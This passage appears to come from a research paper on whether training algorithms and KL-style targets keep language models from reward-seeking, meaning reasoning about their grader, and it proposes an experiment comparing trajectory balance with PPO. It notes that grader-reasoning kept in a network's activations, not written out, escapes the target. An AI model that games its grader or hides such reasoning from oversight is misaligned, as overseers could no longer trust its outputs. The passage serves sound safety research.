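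A mild target protects against reward-seeking here, whichever algorithm trains towards it. The protection weakens if developers periodically replace the reference model with the newly trained one, since each replacement allows another doubling. It also covers only reasoning that the model writes down. A network that reasons about its grader in its activations, but produces the same text as one that doesn't, matches the target equally well.

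### Testing the algorithm separately from the target

Deleu et al. and Zykova-Myzina et al. both held the target fixed and varied the training algorithm. They measured how closely each sampler matched its target, and we can infer little from this about what the networks computed or how they would behave in new situations.

Wu and colleagues examined internal computation when they compared ordinary and myopic training, and found that the algorithm can affect look-ahead even when the target is the same. Like ordinary training, GFlowNet and reinforcement learning losses both let later errors adjust earlier computation, but they can do so in different ways. Trajectory balance uses the final reward to adjust every step of a sequence at once, while detailed balance passes information back one step at a time, as soft Q-learning does. If the loss affects how well a network learns to look ahead, the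 difference may well be larger between these two GFlowNet losses than between either one and its reinforcement learning counterpart.

Kang and colleagues tested their models in unfamiliar scenes, but the two training methods had different targets, and success rates do not show what goal a model has learned.

The documents about graders would make a better test. Researchers could train one copy of a language model by relative trajectory balance and another by KL-regularized PPO, with the same reward, reference model and λ. They would train a third copy on the reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. After checking that the first two copies produced nearly the same outputs on the training tasks, they would give all three copies the contrasting documents.

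If only the target matters, the first two copies should respond to the documents about equally, and the third might respond more. A large difference between the first two would mean that the algorithm had affected something the target didn't determine. The researchers would then have to retrain both on the same practice sequences to find out whether the loss or the choice of samples was responsible.
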